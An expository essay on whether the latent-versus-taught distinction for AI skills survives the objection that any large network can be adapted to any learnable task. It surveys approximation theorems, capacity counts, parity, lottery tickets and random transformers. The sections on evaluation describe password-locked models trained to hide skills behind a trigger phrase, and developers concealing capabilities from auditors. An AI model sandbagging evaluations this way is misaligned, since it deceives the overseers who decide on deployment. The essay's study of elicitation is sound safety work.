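# The objection that every learnable skill is latent in a neural network

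## What is a latent skill, and why might every skill count as one?

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system does something new, people who evaluate such systems call the skill latent if the system had it all along without showing it, and taught if further training put it there. According to the objection examined here, this distinction is empty because any large enough neural network can be made to do anything learnable. Every learnable skill would then be latent in every such network, and calling a skill latent would convey nothing.

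### Networks, training and prompts

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Two networks of the same design with different weights compute different functions. A training algorithm sets the weights by running the network on an example, measuring the error in the output, shifting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeating this many times. Before training, the weights have random values, and the network is called untrained.

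A language model is a network that takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A program picks one of these tokens, a step called decoding, then adds it to the text and runs the network again. In pretraining, developers train the network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. They may then fine-tune the pretrained model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. Writing a prompt, the text placed in the input, doesn't change the weights. "Adaptation" covers fine-tuning, prompting and any other change to the weights, the input or the decoding that somebody makes so that the network performs a task.

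A skill here means reliable performance on a stated kind of task at a stated level of success, such as solving 90% of a set of school arithmetic problems. A network shows a skill if it performs that well under ordinary prompting. A skill is latent if the network is said to have it already but does not show it, and taught if its substance came from the added training and was not in the network before. Elicitation is adaptation meant to bring out a latent skill rather than teach a new one. The distinction between latent and taught skills depends heavily on the words "already" and "substance", but these definitions give no test for either.

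### Why evaluators draw the distinction

Developers test models for dangerous skills, such as helping with biological weapons or attacks on computer systems, before deciding whether to release them. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) warn in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that simple prompting often fails to bring out everything a model can do, so a developer could underestimate a model and make a catastrophic decision to deploy it. A developer could also deliberately hide a model's skills from auditors, which they compare to Volkswagen hiding its cars' high emissions.

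The distinction also affects how hard an attack would be. Suppose a model fails a test of laboratory planning. If the skill is latent, an attacker with a few examples and a little computing power may be able to bring it out. If it has to be taught, the attacker must first get the expertise in a form that a network can learn from. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, describe the second barrier as higher and more predictable. They add that a model with the latent skill and a model without it can start from identical scores, so the failed test does not show which one the evaluator has. In the experiments of *Bits That Count*, a 2026 conference paper that uses the same measure of learned information, eliciting a skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to reach comparable performance.

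An evaluator who distrusts prompting can fine-tune the model and test it again. But as Fabien Roger noted early on in *Password-locked models* (2023), fine-tuning may give too loose an upper bound on what a model can do, because it can teach the model new skills. When the fine-tuned model passes, the evaluator has to work out how much of the result came from skills the model already had and how much from the training examples. The objection extends this worry to every skill. If fine-tuning can teach a model any skill, a pass afterward is no evidence that the skill was there before.

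### Two clear cases

In a password-locked model, the skill is latent because someone trained the model to hide it. Roger made early versions with small language models and sums of one-digit numbers. When the prompt began with the password, a variation on "I watched this 3D movie last weekend", the training examples gave correct answers. Without the password, they gave the total of only the first six numbers. Greenblatt and colleagues describe a general method, which is to collect answers from a strong model and a weak one, then train a network to give the strong answers when the prompt contains the password and the weak answers when it doesn't. In their programming version, a model with seven billion weights writes code about as poorly as one with a billion unless the prompt contains the password.

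A remark about a film contains no information about addition or programming. Whatever skill follows the password must therefore lie in the weights, and it lies there whether or not anyone types the password. (Fine-tuning on a few good examples often brings it out too.)

The taught case is an arbitrary letter cipher. After pretraining ends, someone shuffles the alphabet at random, so that each letter stands for another letter or for itself. The task is to write any given English sentence in this cipher without the key in the prompt. Korrapati, Mendoza and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?*, count 26!, or about 2^88, possible keys for such a cipher, so specifying one takes about 88 bits. A pretrained model can only guess, and will get roughly one letter in 26 right. Fine-tuning on enough pairs of plain and enciphered sentences makes it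 nearly perfect. The model learned the key from those pairs, since a key chosen after pretraining could not have been in the pretrained weights.

The key must be drawn at random because, as Korrapati and colleagues report, capable language models can already decrypt many messages in well-known ciphers such as ROT13, which moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet. Even with a random key, some of the task may already be familiar to the network. The same researchers trained a small network from random weights on more than 250,000 prompts, each with its own random key and a run of matched cipher and plain letters. The network learned to work out unfamiliar keys from the matched letters. A network can thus learn the general procedure without learning any particular key, and fine-tuning on a single cipher then has to add the key. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) uses a similar distinction from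 earlier work between "task retrieval", recalling a task seen in pretraining, and "task learning", learning a mapping that pretraining did not contain.

### The argument

The objection has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A skill is latent in a network if some adaptation makes the network perform it.
2. For every learnable skill, some adaptation makes the network perform it.
3. So every learnable skill is latent in the network, and the word "latent" separates nothing.

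The reasoning is valid, and the second premise is harder to deny than it looks. Saying that a network can learn a skill means that some course of training would make it perform the skill. Training changes the weights, so it is an adaptation. By definition, then, any skill the network can learn is one that some adaptation makes it perform. The premise is open to dispute only if "learnable" means learnable by some network or other. One then has to show that the particular network is large and flexible enough, or that it can be made to perform the skill with its weights frozen. Theorems about what neural networks can do are relevant here, though they aren't needed to establish that an ordinary language model can learn a letter cipher.

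The argument therefore depends almost entirely on premise 1, which has an odd result when applied to the cipher. Fine-tuning makes the model write in the cipher, so the skill was latent before anyone had shuffled the alphabet. By the same reasoning, the roughly 2^88 other ciphers were equally latent. One may take this as a reason to reject the premise. But the objector can accept the result and argue that "latent" means only this if no adaptation is ruled out, so anyone who wants the word to mean more must say which adaptations count and why.

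### Three routes to the conclusion

The adaptation required by premise 1 may be a change to the network's weights, to the input of a frozen network, or to how outputs are sampled and selected.

The most familiar way to adapt a network is to change its weights. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil et al., 2026) reviews evidence that pretrained models need very little such change. In one well-known result, a thousand examples were enough to make a pretrained model follow instructions well. LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains a small update added to them, typically trains fewer than 1% as many parameters as the model has. Such findings are the usual grounds for saying that a skill was already there. But premise 1 allows any number of examples and a change to every weight. An engineer could even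 replace all the weights with those of another network of the same design that already performs the task. That too is an adaptation after which the network performs the skill, so by premise 1 the skill was latent in the original weights.

On the second route the weights stay frozen and only the input changes. Even though the network is unaltered, a new behaviour doesn't prove that it already had the skill, because the prompt may have supplied what was missing. If the prompt contains the cipher's shuffled alphabet, for example, a capable model will encipher sentences with a key it has only just been given. Greenblatt and colleagues try to exclude such cases by counting a model as having a capability if some "reasonable" prompt elicits it, meaning a prompt that does not itself effectively provide the capability. A request to act as a professional translator is reasonable, while a prompt that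 contains a French–English dictionary is not. Soft prompts are harder to judge. A soft prompt is a list of freely chosen number vectors placed before the input, and because these need not correspond to any words, nobody can read it to see whether it contains the dictionary.

The third route is repeated sampling. A language model turns its internal scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which gives every token a probability above zero. Unless the decoding rule cuts off unlikely tokens, every finite text then has some chance of appearing, including the correct answer to any question with a written answer. If the model keeps producing outputs until a checker accepts one, it will eventually give the correct answer. An untrained network would too, but if it picked evenly among 50,000 tokens, a particular answer of 20 tokens would turn up about once in 10^94 attempts. Success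 also depends heavily on the checker, which has to recognise a right answer. Repeated sampling can mislead on multiple-choice questions, because sixteen blind guesses at a question with four options include the right one 99% of the time. *INFUSER* (2026), a study of a training method for reasoning, leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its repeated-sampling comparison for this reason.

Sampling and training are closely connected, as Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, make clear. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its own outputs, usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. If p(y) is the original probability of an output y, R(y) its reward and β the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of such training is a new distribution

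q(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(R(y)/β).

The training multiplies probabilities that are already there. For a rare correct answer to become more likely than a common wrong one, its advantage in reward, divided by β, must exceed the logarithm of the ratio of the wrong answer's original probability to its own. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of one in a million, the wrong one has a probability of one half, and their rewards differ by 1. The correct answer becomes more likely once β falls below about 0.076. The formula allows β to be as small as needed, so any correct answer with a probability above zero can become the more likely one. For the answer that turns up once in 10^94 attempts, this is true only in the formula, because real training would never draw that answer and so would never reward it.

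Li and Liu conclude that a nonzero probability of producing a behaviour is too weak a standard for saying that a model is capable of it. They replace it with "accessible support", the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce within finite budgets for sampling, search and training. They define elicitation as raising the probability of a behaviour already in this set, and creation as enlarging the set. They acknowledge that the extent of the set depends on the budget, the model, the decoding method and the means of evaluation.

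### Which adaptations count?

Other working definitions also add a restriction to premise 1. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) restricts the method. It defines latent capabilities as those that prompting or steering (changing a network's internal values while it runs) can elicit, and absent ones as those that require explicit training. This would not exclude the cipher, because a prompt can contain the key. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) restricts the amount of data. It treats a pretrained capability as relevant to a new task if fine-tuning can adapt it to that task with far less data than pretraining used. This would not exclude the cipher either, since a few sentences that use every letter determine the entire key, and even a training set thousands of times larger would be tiny beside a pretraining corpus.

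A sound restriction may still be possible, but "reasonable", "far smaller" and "within budget" need a defence that does not rely on prior beliefs about which skills are latent. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that they see no principled way to choose a single limit on the size of an adaptation together with a single required score.

The replies differ in what they would put in place of "some adaptation". Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure the shortest program that must be added to the network for it to reach a stated score, and compare tasks by that length. Donoway and colleagues count how many bits of generalizable information the network takes from its training examples. Another reply is to allow only changes that are small and that somebody could find without already knowing the answer. Researchers could also look inside the network to see whether the adapted version reuses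 what the original already computed. Or they could train the network on part of a skill and see whether it acquires the rest. It should not do so for the cipher, because learning what thirteen letters stand for leaves the other thirteen undetermined. The most modest reply is that latency is a matter of degree, but that the word is still useful.

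## What do the universality theorems prove about a given network?

The claim that a large enough neural network can do anything learnable usually rests on universal approximation theorems. A family of networks has the universal approximation property for a class of functions if, for every function in the class, some network in the family comes as close to it as desired. The best-known theorems date from around 1990. They are correct, but they apply to whole families of networks, while the objection is about a single existing network.

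### Some network for every function

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, considered networks with a single hidden layer, which is a row of units between the input and the output. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant, and passes the result through a fixed S-shaped curve σ that runs from 0 to 1. The output is a weighted sum over the N units:

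G(x) = α₁·σ(y₁·x + θ₁) + … + α_N·σ(y_N·x + θ_N).

Here x is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and each unit has input weights y, a constant θ, and a weight α in the output. Cybenko proved that for every continuous function f of such inputs, and every margin of error ε above zero, some sum of this form stays within ε of f(x) for every x. He put no limit on the number of units or the size of the weights.

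Cybenko's proof shows that good weights exist, but not how to find them. It supposes that some continuous function cannot be approximated arbitrarily closely by weighted sums of sigmoids, then derives a contradiction. Cybenko wrote that he had "focused only on existence", and he strongly suspected that the overwhelming majority of approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms".

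Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, independently proved a broader result. It allows curves with jumps and shows that networks can approximate practically any function that comes up in applications, except perhaps on a set of inputs of very small probability. They concluded that when a network fails in practice, the cause must be inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or the lack of a fixed relation between input and target. The theorem does not rule out any of these problems for a particular network. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, then showed that, under mild conditions, every curve works unless it is a polynomial. With a polynomial of degree k, the network's output is always a polynomial of degree k or less,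 however many units it has. They note that their paper "does not concern learning".

All three results show that for every function and every margin of error, some number of units and some setting of the weights will approximate the function within that margin. The function comes first, and the mathematician then picks a network to suit it. For the objection to hold, the network must come first, with its size and weights already fixed, and the skill second. The first order doesn't imply the second, just as the fact that every whole number has a larger one doesn't imply that some whole number is larger than all the others.

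The theorems also hold equally for a pretrained model and an untrained network of the same design, so they don't show what pretraining put into the weights. Some newer results do fix the weights first. In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) fix a small network with random weights and then construct a soft prompt for each function, though the prompt needs one vector for every labelled point it encodes.

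### Counting what a network of fixed size can compute

Counting functions shows that the claim "any network can be trained toward any function" is false as it stands. A function that gives a yes or no answer to a 20-bit input has 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible inputs. Each input can have either answer, so there are 2^1,048,576 such functions. A network with 10,000 weights, stored at 16 bits each, has 160,000 bits of weights, so it can compute at most 2^160,000 different functions. That is at most one in 2^888,576 of the possible functions, or about one in 10^267,488.

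The claim fails even if some errors are allowed. For nearly all of these tables, no setting of the 160,000 bits gets more than about 73% of the entries right, compared with 50% for blind guessing. If the stated level of success is 90%, the network will fall short on nearly all of them, whatever the training method.

This count does not limit Cybenko's theorem because the theorem lets the number of units grow and uses real-valued weights, whose unlimited digits can hold a great deal of information. Leshno and colleagues point out that, for functions of one variable, an activation function can be contrived so that a single unit with three adjustable numbers can approximate every continuous function on every interval. On a computer that stores each number in 16 bits, those three numbers have only 2^48 possible combinations.

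Trained networks also seem to hold much less than their storage would allow. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-type language models on random data, which can only be memorized. The models stored at most about 3.6 bits per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per weight for random labels in another family of small networks. At 3.6 bits per weight, the network with 10,000 weights would hold about 3% of the table, and one with about 290,000 weights could hold all of it. But each extra input bit doubles the table. For 50 input bits (about seven letters of ordinary text), the network would need around 300 trillion weights.

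The count applies to adaptations too. Adaptations that take k bits to write down can turn a given network into at most 2^k others. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports a lower bound of 2.00 bits per trained weight for a LoRA update to one pretrained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. At that rate, an update with a million weights holds about two million random bits, which is more than enough for an 88-bit cipher key but far too few for an arbitrary function of a paragraph of text.

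### Fitting random labels

The count limits what a network can do over all possible inputs. On a finite set of training examples, networks can fit almost anything. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated this with CIFAR10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The researchers replaced every label with a random one, and a network with about 1.6 million weights learned the random labels of 100% of the training images. On new images it scored 9.78%, no better than guessing. The same network scored 85.75% on new images when trained on the true labels.

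Training on random labels took longer by only a small constant factor, with the same training settings, though the researchers had expected it to stall or slow down badly. The networks fitted random labels even when pure noise replaced the photographs. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in a thousand categories, a larger network learned 95.20% of the random labels.

All of this is consistent with the count. Fifty thousand labels from ten classes amount to about 166,000 bits, or a tenth of a bit per weight. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d weights can assign any labels to n examples of d numbers each. The required size depends on the small number of examples and hardly at all on the enormous number of possible images.

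A network that has memorized 50,000 arbitrary labels hasn't acquired a skill. There is no task beyond the list, because the label of one image has no bearing on the label of the next. It follows that a perfect score on the training examples is no evidence that a skill was latent, or even that the network now has one. An evaluator has to test the adapted network on fresh cases. (The measure that Donoway and colleagues propose is meant to leave such lists out.)

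The experiment gives another reason to doubt the objection. The network, its size and its training method were the same in both runs, and only the labels differed, yet one run ended at 86% accuracy on new images and the other at 10%. Any full explanation of success on new cases must therefore include more than the capacity to fit anything, and the universality theorems concern only that capacity. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes the puzzle as a learning algorithm that generalizes well even though the class of functions open to it is not simple.

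A network can learn something useful even by memorizing. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), researchers trained networks on CIFAR10 images with random labels, then fine-tuned them on different images. The earlier training helped under some settings, because the networks had learned properties of the images, and hurt under others, because the later layers had become too specialized. So a network that scores poorly on new cases may still have learned something from its training.

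### Functions that training does not find

A network may be able to represent a function and still never learn it. In the standard example, parity, someone secretly chooses some positions in a string of d bits, and the network must tell whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd or even. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 10d units on random strings labeled with the correct answers. For every secret choice, some setting of this network's weights computes the parity exactly. But training became harder as d grew, and at around 30 bits the network made no progress beyond chance in any reasonable time.

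The reason lies in the gradient, the direction in which each training step shifts the weights to lower the error. For training to succeed, this direction has to depend on the secret choice. But any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all strings, so they are as unrelated as two functions can be. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that, for a collection H of functions unrelated in this sense, the variance of the gradient across possible targets is at most

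G(w)² / |H|,

where |H| is the number of functions and G(w) bounds how strongly the network's output responds to small changes in its weights w. There are 2^d parities, so at 30 bits the bound is about a billionth of G(w)². Whichever positions the secret contains, the gradient is almost the same. The result holds for every architecture, so a wider or deeper network won't help.

Secret parities are easy to learn by other means. Each example gives one equation about the secret positions, and a program can usually solve for all 30 by elimination after a few dozen examples. The secret also takes only 30 bits to specify, against 88 for the letter cipher, which fine-tuning teaches easily. The cipher is easier to learn through training because a network makes fewer errors once it knows what one letter stands for, so it can learn the key a letter at a time. By contrast, a guess at the parity with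 29 positions right and one wrong does no better than chance.

The parity result refutes a natural, weaker version of the slogan, that a network can be trained to compute any function it can represent. It does not refute premise 1, that some adaptation would make the network perform the skill. Premise 1 allows any adaptation, and someone who knew the secret could set the right weights by hand.

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, dismiss this kind of success as uninformative because a designer who knows the target and may choose the starting weights can build the target in. They therefore require starting weights that do not depend on which function is the target. They prove that for any class of functions that some algorithm can learn efficiently from examples, there is a network of moderate size, with specially built starting weights, that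 learns the class about as well as the algorithm does. "Efficiently" means that the time and the number of examples grow no faster than a fixed power of the input length.

Parities are among these classes, so gradient training can learn them if it begins from the right starting weights. With those weights, each update carries out part of the other learning algorithm. Training on one example at a time matters because the gradient from a single example still depends on that example's label. When Abbe and Sandon average the gradient over very large batches and add a little noise, the signal cancels out, and no starting weights allow the network to learn random parities in a feasible number of steps.

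This is the nearest thing to a proof that gradient training can teach anything learnable, but it still doesn't apply to a given network. The network is again designed after the class of functions is chosen, and its designer builds a learning procedure into the starting weights instead of using random or pretrained ones. One could reasonably say that such a network has a latent skill at learning parities but gets the particular secret from the examples. Something similar could be said of the small network of Korrapati and colleagues once it had learned to work out unfamiliar cipher keys.

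### The claim that every output has a nonzero probability

The argument from sampling seems to reach the objection's conclusion while avoiding all these difficulties. It starts from the point that softmax gives every text some probability. This has the logical order the objection requires, because it holds for every text in a single network with fixed weights.

Knowing that an answer has a probability above zero also tells us almost nothing about the network. The network that picks evenly among 50,000 tokens gives every 20-token answer, right or wrong, a probability of about 10^−94, and every 100-token answer a probability of about 10^−470. With the letter cipher, the network gives some probability to the sentence enciphered under the correct key and some to its version under each of the other keys, so a probability above zero doesn't distinguish the correct version from the rest.

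Nonzero probabilities can differ so much in size that an evaluator would want to treat them very differently. If a model gives each correct token of a 100-token answer a probability of 0.9, it produces the whole answer about once in 38,000 attempts. By contrast, random token sequences in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* have an average code length of 1,068 bits under the pretrained model Qwen2.5-0.5B. A code length of L bits corresponds to a probability of 2^−L, so a sequence at that average has a probability below 10^−321.

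### From any function to any learnable skill

The objector should drop "any function", which would barely weaken the objection. Almost all of the tables in the counting example have no description much shorter than the table itself, so nobody could learn one except by memorizing it entry by entry. But the skills that evaluators ask about, such as arithmetic, translation and writing in a cipher, follow procedures, or at least regularities, that are far shorter than a table of every possible input and output. Abbe and Sandon cite a known result that fits this difference: if a program computes a yes/no function in T steps, a network whose size is at most proportional to T² can compute it too.

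A network can be large enough for a skill that training cannot find, as the parities showed, so the premise must also require that training can reach the skill. The premise is then that, for every skill that some course of training can give a network of this size and design, some adaptation makes this particular network perform it. This holds whatever the network's present weights are, because wiping them and training again from a better start is also an adaptation. This version of the premise needs no universality theorem. It excludes arbitrary tables that exceed the network's capacity and secret parities that no available training finds. It still covers the letter cipher and any dangerous skill that developers could train into a model of that design.

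## When an untrained network is made to perform a task, where is the skill?

Experiments that leave a network's random weights in place support the objection much better than experiments that wipe the weights and train again. Retraining does not show that the old weights contained anything. In the stronger experiments, researchers add something at the network's input or output, or delete some of its connections, and the network then performs a task that had no influence on its weights. Since nobody trained those weights, anyone who thinks the skill comes from training has to say where it is. One way to find out is to examine what the researchers changed in each case and how much of the skill that change could hold.

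### Training only the output layer

The oldest results of this kind concern random features. A random-features model is Cybenko's sum with random values for the input weights and constants, so that training sets only the output weights. Each unit computes an arbitrary property of the input, called a feature, and its output weight determines how much that feature counts. Finding the best output weights is a linear regression. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht popularized the method in papers from 2007 and 2008. They first used random cosine waves to approximate a kernel, a standard measure of how similar two inputs are. They later proved that, for a certain class of functions, the error of the best such sum shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√k as the number of features k grows.

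That class leaves out some very simple functions. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) cites a proof that random features cannot approximate even a single ReLU unit unless their number, or the size of the output weights, grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A ReLU unit outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. So a random network with a trained output layer falls well short of "anything learnable" at any practical size. Where the method does work, two skills built on the same random features differ only in the output weights, and training sets all of those weights.

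### Deleting weights

A more surprising result needs no new weights at all. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, gave every weight in a random network a score and let the network use only the weights with the highest scores in each layer. Training changed the scores and never the weights. They applied this to Wide ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with 69 million weights, in which all the weights of a layer had the same size and a random sign. After training on ImageNet, the 30% of the weights that remained classified 73.3% of new images correctly. ResNet-34, a network of about the same size as the remainder, reaches the same accuracy when trained in the usual way. (Wide ResNet-50 itself reaches 78.1% with ordinary training.)

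Ramanujan and colleagues explain why such a subnetwork should exist. If each subnetwork has a tiny probability q of being good enough, the chance that none of S subnetworks is good enough is roughly (1 − q)^S, which approaches zero as the network grows. But if only one subnetwork in 1/q is good enough, specifying it takes about log₂(1/q) bits, so the rarer the good subnetworks are, the more information the choice must contain.

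The choice is a mask, a list of which weights to keep and which to drop. A mask over k weights can hold up to k bits, or about 0.88k if it must keep exactly 30% of them. For Wide ResNet-50, a 30% mask can hold about 61 million bits. The labels of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images amount to about 13 million bits, so the mask could hold all of them more than four times over, and training used those labels to choose it. The experiments also suggest that the choice of mask matters a great deal. With every weight kept, the network's answers were random. Accuracy was best with 30% to 70% of the weights kept, which Ramanujan and colleagues attribute to there being the most possible subnetworks when about half the weights are kept. When they widened the network but kept the same number of weights, so that there were more subnetworks to choose from, accuracy rose again.

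Malach and colleagues proved that this works in general for networks of ReLU units. A random network that is twice as deep as a target network, and wide enough, very probably contains a subnetwork that closely matches the target on every input of limited size. To match each weight in the target, they keep a combination of random weights that comes close to it and delete the others. Deleting whole units instead of single weights is much weaker, and in a network with one hidden layer it achieves no more than random features do.

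Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020) showed in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* that the random network can be far smaller if several random weights can add up to one target weight. The number of random weights needed per target weight then grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. They also proved that a single random network can, with high probability, yield every target network of a given size. The random network can therefore be fixed before the target function is chosen, as the objection requires. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (2025) extends the proof to transformers, the design behind most current language models.

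Pensia and colleagues tried their method on a trained network that recognizes handwritten digits. For each of its 397,000 weights, a solver picked from about 21 random numbers a subset that added up to the weight within 0.01. The rebuilt network kept the original's accuracy of 97.19%. Specifying a subset of 21 numbers takes up to 21 bits, whereas specifying a number between −1 and 1 to the same precision takes fewer than seven. The mask, which records the chosen subsets, therefore encodes the trained weights in terms of the random numbers, and uses more bits than writing the weights down directly.

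A better-designed random network would not make the mask much shorter. Pensia and colleagues proved that a random network needs on the order of d²·log(1/ε) weights to be able to match any linear function with d² weights to within ε, whatever distribution the random weights come from. Their proof uses the fact that there must be at least as many masks as there are targets to tell apart, so the mask has to hold about as much information as the target's own weights would. *No Free Prune* (2024) similarly concludes that when a network is pruned and then trained, a mask derived from training adds to the network's effective number of parameters.

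Masks work for language too. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) used one layer of random weights repeatedly, with a different mask each time. On a standard translation test, the masked network scored 29.45 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of agreement with human translations. Adding a pretrained table of word vectors raised the score to 34.14, or 98% of what a small trained transformer achieved, but that improvement came from a component trained on text.

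### Training only the embeddings

A transformer begins with an embedding, a table that gives every token and every position in the text a list of numbers. Its middle layers transform these lists and use attention to let each position take in information from others. An output table then turns the final list into probabilities for the next token. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, trained the embedding and output tables and left the middle layers random.

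With two middle layers and lists of 1,024 numbers, these networks scored 100% on test examples of four tasks: adding numbers modulo 199, adding ten-digit numbers, finding the value that followed a given marker in a long sequence, and deciding whether up to 60 parentheses were balanced. On the parentheses task, they beat fully trained transformers of the same size, which scored 92.3%. For addition modulo 199, training arranged the numbers in a circle, as it often does in fully trained networks. Zhong and Andreas conclude that transformers have some algorithmic capabilities before any training and that suitable inputs give access to them.

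This is the best evidence for the objection, because the trained tables could not do these tasks alone. An embedding handles each token separately, so the random layers must do every step that combines tokens, such as adding two numbers or matching one parenthesis with another. The tables also cannot store the answers to the ten-digit sums, since there are about 10^20 such sums.

However, the random layers have to be very wide. With lists of 16 numbers, the random network got 1.3% of the sums modulo 199 right, while a fully trained network of that size got 97.2%. The result also depends on which parts the researchers train. When they trained only the output table, which turns the transformer into a random-features model, it learned 47.9% of the training sums and got 0.4% of new ones right, about the same as guessing.

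Zhong and Andreas attribute the successes to what they call subspace selection. Training the tables steers the network's activity into a few directions in which the random layers happen to compute the right function. In the sums modulo 199, ten directions accounted for 72.9% of the variation in the embeddings, compared with 42.0% in the fully trained network. A wide random network has many directions, but only small computations fit into a few of them. When they trained random transformers to imitate other small transformers, the error rose sharply as the lists in the imitated network grew from 12 numbers to 32.

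Random transformers did badly on tasks that require storing a lot of information. When trained to memorize arbitrary answers for 262,144 pairs of numbers, a random transformer learned 4.5% of them, and a fully trained one learned 80.5%. The random transformer stored 0.41 bits per trained parameter, compared with 2.88 for the fully trained one. On a collection of simple children's stories, a random transformer's uncertainty about the next token was on average equivalent to choosing among 14 equally likely tokens, compared with about four for the best fully trained networks. Its stories were mostly grammatical but made little sense. A fully trained network with 0.7 million parameters did about as well as this random transformer, which had about 10 million trained parameters.

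The parentheses task is the easiest one for working out how much of the skill was in the tables. It has only four tokens, and training the token table and the output table, without the table of positions, was enough for 100% accuracy. Together these two tables hold 8,192 numbers, which could store about 3,400 bits at 0.41 bits each. A short program that checks parentheses takes about a hundred characters, or 800 bits. The tables therefore have room for the entire procedure, but this doesn't show that they contain it. So this count, unlike the count of masks, doesn't settle how much of the skill the random layers supplied.

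### A soft prompt that contains the data

Hsu and Lai base their soft prompts for random networks on an old statistical method. Suppose someone knows the values y₁, …, yₙ of a function at the points x₁, …, xₙ and wants to estimate its value at a new point x. The Nadaraya–Watson estimator averages the known values and gives nearby points more weight:

K(x) = Σᵢ exp(−|x − xᵢ|²/2h²)·yᵢ / Σᵢ exp(−|x − xᵢ|²/2h²).

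The bandwidth h sets how quickly a point's influence fades with distance.

An attention layer does almost the same thing. It gives each vector in the input a score that depends on the new point x, takes the exponential of every score, divides by the total, and uses the results as weights in an average. It would therefore reproduce the estimator if each prompt vector pᵢ received the right score and contributed the value yᵢ. When one multiplies out the square in the formula, the term with |x|² is the same for all points and cancels. What remains can be written as linear equations for each prompt vector:

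- A·pᵢ = xᵢ/h²
- b·pᵢ = −|xᵢ|²/2h² + β
- v·pᵢ = yᵢ

A, b and v come from the network's random weights. A point with m coordinates gives m + 2 equations, and the unknowns are the entries of pᵢ. Most of the experiments had five equations and 256 unknowns. If the weights are drawn from a bell curve, a solution exists with probability 1. The new point also attends to itself, which adds an unwanted term to the average. Raising the constant β shrinks that term by a factor of e^(−β). With small changes, the same method works when the embedding and output layers are random too.

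Hsu and Lai prove that the average squared error is at most of the order of

n^(−2a/(2a + d)) · (log n)^(1 + 3d/2),

where d is the number of dimensions in which the inputs really vary and a, between 0 and 1, describes how smooth the function is. The cost in prompt length is modest for simple inputs and enormous for complicated ones. Leaving the logarithm aside, for the smoothest case (a = 1) in two dimensions, cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many prompt vectors. In ten dimensions it takes a million times as many. In tests with points on a sphere, the prompted network was practically indistinguishable from the estimator.

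Hsu and Lai describe pretraining as optional in this sense. But the equations also show that the prompt is the data set, written in a code that the random weights determine. Anyone who knows the weights can multiply pᵢ by v to recover yᵢ, and by A and h² to recover xᵢ. Without a prompt, a network of this kind can compute only a constant plus a weighted sum of the coordinates of x, whatever its weights, because attention has only one vector to average. Any nonlinearity in the function therefore comes from the prompt. The network supplies the weighted averaging, which is the same for every function.

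### A codebook for a universal machine

A universal Turing machine is a simple abstract computer that can run any program from a description of it. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) proves that language models can imitate one, even with random weights. The proof uses an equivalent system that works on a string of symbols. At each step, the system reads the first two symbols, finds the rule for that pair, adds the rule's one or two symbols to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol. The universal version has 249 symbols and 1,857 rules. If a model follows every rule correctly and an ordinary program keeps adding its outputs to the string, together they can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory.

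The researchers found a prompt listing all the rules that got Llama 4, a trained model, to follow every one. A random model can't read a list of rules, so they trained a codebook for it, made up of an encoder network that turns each symbol into a list of numbers as the model's input and a decoder network that turns the model's output back into a symbol. They trained only the encoder and decoder, using all 1,857 rules, until the frozen model between them gave the right result for every rule. With lists of 64 numbers, this succeeded in all 30 attempts for each of three kinds of network, and some attempts took only about 1,000 training steps.

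Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that language models have their computational power before training, and that training gives them programmability, meaning that people can more easily find an input that produces the computation they want. They add that when a model fails to show some behaviour, one can in principle always blame the prompt, which is very close to the objection that every learnable skill is latent in the network.

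The codebook is large compared with the rules, though. The outputs of the 1,857 rules take about 15,000 bits to write down. The codebook has 64 numbers for each of the 249 symbols and a stop sign, or 16,000 numbers in all. At 16 bits each, they take up 256,000 bits, about 17 times as many as the rules need. The researchers trained the codebook on every rule, as their proof required, so no rules were left to test whether the model had learned anything general. In this respect the training resembles Zhang and colleagues' fitting of random labels.

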